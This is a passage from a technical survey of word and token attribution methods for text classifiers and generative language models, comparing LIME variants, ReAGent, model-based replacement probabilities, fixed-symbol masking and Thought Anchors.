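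The variant did no better than ordinary LIME at matching human highlights. On SST, its precision was slightly lower (0.463 against 0.483) and its recall slightly higher (0.700 against 0.688). These differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they don't show that BERT's replacements made LIME worse.

Fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 improved its predictions but otherwise made little difference. The average loss (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability) fell from 3.50 to 3.29 on the test reviews, which makes the correct token about 23 per cent more probable on geometric average. Agreement with human highlights hardly changed. In the retraining test, the fine-tuned version did better than the original BERT in five rows and worse in four, and their average accuracies were almost equal, at 71.9 and 72.0 per cent. Ordinary LIME averaged 75.1 per cent. These results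 suggest that the replacement words need to be plausible, but that it makes little difference whether they come from general English or from film reviews.

### From words to phrases

Pham and colleagues suggest that averaging over replacements may be more useful for phrases than for single words, because deleting several neighbouring words affects the classifier more. Harbecke and Alt expect that tasks with long inputs are not very sensitive to the loss of a single word. If so, a phrase or sentence would be a better unit for a text like those in MultiRC, with its 299 tokens.

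The LIME results support this suggestion only indirectly, because LIME removes words scattered across the text, while a phrase is a block of adjacent words. Deleting a block can leave good English. Deleting "but very glum" from the review "good film, but very glum." leaves "good film,.", which only needs its comma removed. Deleting "glum" alone leaves "good film, but very.", which is a worse sentence. A large drop in the output after deleting a phrase may just mean that the phrase was important, so the drop alone doesn't show that the phrase needed a realistic replacement.

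BERT also has trouble replacing phrases. When it fills gaps independently, it does worst on neighbouring ones, and filling them in sequence makes the result depend on the order. The replacement must also have the same number of tokens as the original, so the average would compare "stepping stone" only with other two-token phrases.

The better argument for scoring whole phrases is predictability. If the classifier depends on "stepping stone", the phrase can get a high score when both words are masked together, but not when either is masked alone. The planted-rule test suggested earlier for "stepping stone" could show whether this advantage outweighs the problems, if the test also compared joint averaging with deleting the whole phrase.

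## Averaging over words in a language model's prompt

A classifier gives one probability per label, but a generative language model, such as GPT or Llama, writes its output one token at a time and gives each token a probability. To score the words of a prompt, we first have to choose which probability to use in place of f(x).

It can be the probability of a single next token. If a prompt mentions Tennessee and ends just before the name of a city, one can ask which words made "Nashville" likely. It can also be the probability of a whole response. The model writes the response once, and one then keeps it fixed and computes how likely the same words are after an altered prompt. For a response r of L tokens and a prompt x, this probability is a product:

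p(r | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · p(r_L | x, r₁, …, r_(L−1))

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a part of the input as influencing a response if removing that part lowers the response's probability. A high score therefore means that the word made this particular response more likely, but doesn't show what the model would have written without it.

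Multiplying the probabilities of many tokens gives a tiny number, about 10⁻¹⁵ for fifty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, so researchers compare logarithms instead of subtracting probabilities. When a probability is this small, its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal.

### ReAGent's loop

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, brought replacement by a masked language model to generated text. Their method scores the context of one target token, such as "Nashville", in a loop:

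1. Give every context token a random score.
2. Pick 30 per cent of the context tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts in their places.
3. Subtract the target token's new probability from its original one. Call the difference Δp.
4. Add ln((1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)) to the running score of every replaced token and subtract it from the running score of every other token.
5. Put the running scores through a softmax, so that they are positive and add up to one.
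6. Replace the lowest-scored tokens (70 per cent of the context by default) with RoBERTa's predictions. If the target token is still among the model's three likeliest next tokens, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the probability of "Nashville" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, Δp is 0.4 and the change in step 4 is 0.85. After the softmax, each replaced token's score has risen by a factor of about 5.4 relative to the score of each token left in place. One round can't distinguish "Tennessee" from an irrelevant word selected in the same 30 per cent, so the method relies on many random selections, much as LIME does. Zhao and Shan run the loop from three random starts and average the results.

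This method differs from a full weighted average because each round tries only one word per gap, regardless of its probability, and changes several gaps at once. The final scores have no unit and are never negative, so they can't be used to tell whether a word made the target *less* likely. Their size also depends on when the loop stops, because each round adds to the running totals. The differences between these totals tend to grow, and the softmax then assigns a growing share of the total to a few tokens.

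ReAGent doesn't solve the problem with predictable words either. If RoBERTa always replaces a certain token with itself, Δp is the same whether or not the random selection includes that token, so on average the token gets the same score as one that doesn't affect the language model's prediction.

### Realistic words against random ones

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on three GPT models with 354 million to 6 billion parameters and three OPT models (a family from Meta) of similar sizes. The models had to complete a text containing a hint such as "Tennessee" and a distracting sentence, answer why-questions about short stories, and continue biographies. Zhao and Shan used the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency mentioned earlier, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Averaging the results by task and by model gave 18 comparisons with seven other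 methods, and ReAGent came first in 17 of them.

The test blanks out vectors instead of inserting RoBERTa's words, so it didn't favor ReAGent by replacing words the way ReAGent does. But the comparison included only gradient methods, attention methods and LIME. Without single-token deletion or masking, we can't tell whether the realistic replacements explain ReAGent's results.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that the measures use a method's scores directly as the probabilities of keeping or removing tokens. A method with larger scores on average therefore removes more of the text in one test and keeps more of it in the other, so it can do better in both without ranking the words any better. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods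 have the same mean. ReAGent's results also vary with its settings. On the smallest GPT model and the hint task, its soft comprehensiveness ranges from 1.48 to 4.01 over seven rows of settings. The main comparison reports 4.01 for ReAGent and 1.87 for the next best method.

The most relevant experiment for averaging is in an appendix, where Zhao and Shan swap RoBERTa's predictions for random tokens or for random tokens of the same part of speech. Averaging their figures over the six models gives the following, where the last two columns are logarithms relative to random scores and higher is better:

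| Replacements | Rounds before stopping | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's predictions | 247 | 4.23 | 1.39 |
| Same part of speech | 2,283 | 3.07 | 1.32 |
| Random tokens | 4,082 | 6.92 | 1.30 |

Zhao and Shan write that the two alternatives perform poorly. Both are slow, but random tokens gave the highest soft comprehensiveness on all six models, and RoBERTa gave the highest soft sufficiency on only one. The comparison isn't quite fair to RoBERTa, because the loop with random tokens ran about 17 times as long, which makes the scores less noisy and more concentrated. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that realistic words lead to more faithful scores.

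Using RoBERTa clearly saves time, partly because of the stopping rule. Few models would still predict the target with random tokens in most of the context. Even at 247 rounds, with two runs of the target model per round and three random starts, ReAGent takes about 1,500 runs for each generated token, while deleting the tokens of a 36-token prompt one by one takes 37 runs.

### Replacements from the explained model

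*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from Argonne National Laboratory, returns to the full weighted average but takes the replacement probabilities from the model being explained instead of a masked language model.

The obstacle is that a left-to-right model predicts a token only from the text before it, while a replacement has to fit the text after it as well. The researchers get around this with Bayes' rule. Let "before" and "after" be the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap, and let the sum run over every token v in the vocabulary:

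p(w | before, after) = p(w | before) · p(after | before, w) / Σ p(v | before) · p(after | before, v)

A left-to-right model can compute every probability on the right. The first factor comes from running the model on the text before the gap. The second is the product of the model's probabilities for the remaining prompt tokens, with the candidate w in the gap. Continuing the same run through the fixed response gives p(r | prompt with w).

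Take the prompt "Strong coffee keeps me" with the response "awake", and suppose that only three tokens fit between "Strong" and "keeps me" (all the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Probability after "Strong" | Probability of "keeps me" next | Product | Replacement probability | Probability of "awake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.0060 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| tea | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
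| winds | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

"Winds" is the likeliest word after "Strong", but "keeps" rarely follows a plural, so its replacement probability is only 0.1. The weighted average for "awake" is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.43. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability with the token over its probability without knowledge of the token:

log₂(0.50/0.43) = 0.22 bits

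Because both sets of probabilities come from one model, they fit a single joint distribution. This makes Kim and colleagues' derivation exact, when it was only approximate with two separately trained networks. But it is exact only for the model's own distribution over text, which may not match what users type. Developers often fine-tune chat models on the answers alone, so these models get little training in predicting the words of a question.

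### A limit from mutual information

Write t for the scored token, c for the rest of the prompt and r for the response. The score is

A = log [p(r | t, c) / p(r | c)]

Multiplying the top and bottom by p(t | c) gives

A = log [p(r, t | c) / (p(r | c) · p(t | c))]

This is the *pointwise mutual information* of the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt. It compares the probability of the two occurring together with what that probability would be if they were independent. The expression treats t and r alike, so we can also turn it around:

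A = log [p(t | r, c) / p(t | c)]

The score therefore also measures how much easier the response makes it to guess the token. In the example, "awake" raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.6 to 0.70, again a gain of 0.22 bits.

The limit follows at once. The top of the fraction is a probability and can't exceed 1, and the bottom is the token's predictability q, so

A ≤ −log q

"Coffee" could score at most 0.74 bits. A token with a predictability of 0.99 could score at most 0.015 bits, equivalent to making the response 1 per cent more likely. Negative scores have no such limit. As explained earlier, log-odds scores can exceed −log q when a classifier is confident, but a long response is hardly ever probable enough for that to happen.

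Using one model removes the mismatch between models, but predictable words still get low scores. This problem may well be worse in prompts, because users repeat important information. Suppose someone writes that a patient is allergic to penicillin and, two sentences later, asks what to prescribe instead of penicillin. If each mention makes the other predictable with probability 0.99, neither can score more than 0.015 bits, even if replacing both with another drug would change the answer entirely.

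### Seven prompts and eight small models

The Argonne researchers computed scores for seven short prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They also report the *entropy* of the replacement probabilities for each score, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is zero if only one token fits and largest if all tokens fit equally well. They compute the entropy once from the prompt alone and once from the prompt and the response. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, as expected from the limit.

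GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the oldest of the eight, were exceptions. They often gave high entropy to tokens with scores near zero, and the researchers interpret many such "noise tokens" as a sign of poor training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from seven prompts. One of the prompts lists what a hiker packed: "her tent, hiking boots, a warm jacket, and food". Many things could replace "tent" without changing how the view from the summit made her feel, so even a perfectly trained model could give "tent" high entropy and a score near zero.

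They also compute the KL divergence between the replacement probabilities without and with the response. This equals −Σ p(w | c) · A_w, where A_w is the score that token w would have had in that place. The divergence is therefore the negative of the average score over all candidates, and it can be large even when the actual token's score is near zero. This happened with the question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" for a small Llama model, whose response began with "1997?". Given the response, "in" became more likely than the question mark, presumably because "launched in 1997?" reads better than "launched? 1997?".

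Negative scores helped find a better prompt. The same Llama model answered a question about a passage with a muddled remark about "a simple declarative sentence". The token "age" in the heading "Passage" had a negative score, and "entence", the end of "Sentence", was a more likely candidate. Rerunning the model with the heading changed to "Sentence" gave a more coherent answer that began "The answer is 1997", as did changing it to the nonsense word "Passentence". The method alone can't show whether a new prompt will produce a better answer, because it keeps the old response fixed.

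In another experiment, the researchers replaced each token with its most likely candidates, using enough of them to cover 90 per cent of the probability, and had the models generate new responses. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero led to more varied responses. This result is partly automatic, because if the original token has a predictability above 0.9, it is the only candidate, and the response can't change under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token).

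For six of the models, the researchers compared their score with ReAGent, LIME, two gradient methods and occlusion, which masks or replaces one token or span at a time. They used deletion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of random changes. They conclude that their score was better than or close to the others in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods with similar results, and the deletion test replaced tokens, which tends to favour scores based on replacement.

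The full method takes too much computation for routine use. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs, each through the rest of the prompt and the response. The researchers used a supercomputer's GPUs and suggest keeping only the most likely candidates in future. Finding those candidates is harder with GPT-2 than with BERT, which gives all the replacement probabilities in one run. A shortlist made quickly would have to rely on the text before the gap, and a one-word shortlist for the gap after "Strong" would contain "winds" and miss "coffee". The method also requires the model's probabilities for the words of the prompt, which are easy to get from a model on one's own computer but not through a chatbot.

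### Fixed symbols in recent methods

Most of the other recent work on generative models doesn't average over replacements. It removes text, or puts one fixed thing in its place:

- *Nothing.* Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sentences or other passages and measure the response's log-probability. From these measurements they learn how much weight to give each attention head (a component that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on), so that attention alone can predict the effect of removing a passage from a new text.
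- *The marker that ends a text.* Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, put it in place of all the tokens to be explained at once and divide the change in the response's log-probability among them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the same marker to blot out whole sentences when testing scores.
- *The padding symbol.* Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use its vector to find out how much a response depends on an image and how much on the text.
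- *A mask symbol or vector.* Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, call this common practice. They mask many combinations of words to find those that affect the log-odds of the right answer only together, such as "green hand" in the sense of a beginner.
- *The original token, made invisible.* *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to a token in its tests, which leaves the positions of all the other tokens unchanged.

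*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) likewise masks one token at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking.

Speed probably explains much of this. Replacing tokens with a fixed symbol takes only one run per token or set of tokens, and prompts can now be thousands of tokens long. It is hard to say whether using a fixed symbol reduces accuracy, because hardly anyone has directly compared the two approaches on generative models.

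Liang and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing ReAGent with a plain perturbation baseline on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B across 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The baseline beat ReAGent on both deletion measures in 12 of the 13. However, their deletion test replaces tokens with the end-of-text marker, which may put ReAGent at a disadvantage because it relies on realistic words.

Without removing any tokens, they also measured how much of the relevant evidence, such as a key and its number hidden in a long text, was among the highest-scored tokens. The perturbation baseline found more than ReAGent in nine of eleven tasks, though often by less than two percentage points. Both did badly in absolute terms. A random tenth of the tokens would contain about 10 per cent of the evidence. With the same number of tokens selected, when the prompt asked for eight numbers, ReAGent found 0.5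 per cent and the baseline 1 per cent, while Liang and colleagues' own method found 14 per cent.

ReAGent also did poorly on questions about images in Yuan and colleagues' tests. It came last of eight methods on MMStar, a set of such questions, when image and text tokens were ranked together. But RoBERTa can't fill in a piece of an image, so this is hardly a fair test of replacing words.

### Sentences that the model writes again

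Replacement is a more natural fit for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) score the importance of each sentence in this reasoning. They cut the text off just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They then do the same with the sentence kept in place, and score the sentence by the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

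Bogdan and colleagues ran into the predictability problem with whole sentences. If the model writes nearly the same sentence again, the new continuation is little help in judging whether the sentence mattered. They therefore keep only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, which they judge by comparing vectors that represent the two sentences. This is the same fix as leaving the original word out of the average. It is easier to defend here than for "hot" before "air balloons", because the model itself wrote every alternative and all the text that follows it. The fix still needs enough alternatives, and few remain when the model writes the same sentence almost every time.

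They applied the method to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored higher than those that carry out a calculation. When they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. They explain that an earlier sentence may already have determined that the model would do the calculation, so removing the calculation and letting the model continue changes little.

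Bogdan and colleagues also compared these scores with the effect of blocking attention to a sentence, one of the few direct comparisons between replacing text and hiding it. The two methods ranked the influence of one sentence on another quite differently, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues still consider this correlation substantial, because replacement includes indirect effects that blocking attention aims to exclude.

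A removed idea can also reappear later in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times one must intervene to keep a sentence's content from reappearing, and proposes a stricter score based on continuations in which that content never reappears. Neither measure applies directly to a user's prompt, because the words after the removed word must stay as the user wrote them.
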